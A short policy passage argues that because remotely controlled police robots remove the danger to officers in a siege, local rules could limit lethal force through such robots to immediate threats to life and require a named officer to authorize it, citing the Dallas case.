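A robot can protect officers in a siege, but it also weakens their usual reason for shooting, that the suspect may kill them. If the suspect can reach only a machine, the police can often wait. They may still need to act if the suspect can shoot other people, as Dallas police believed. Local rules could therefore allow police to use lethal force through a remotely controlled robot only when someone's life is in immediate danger and waiting would not remove the threat. The rules could also require a named officer to make that decision.
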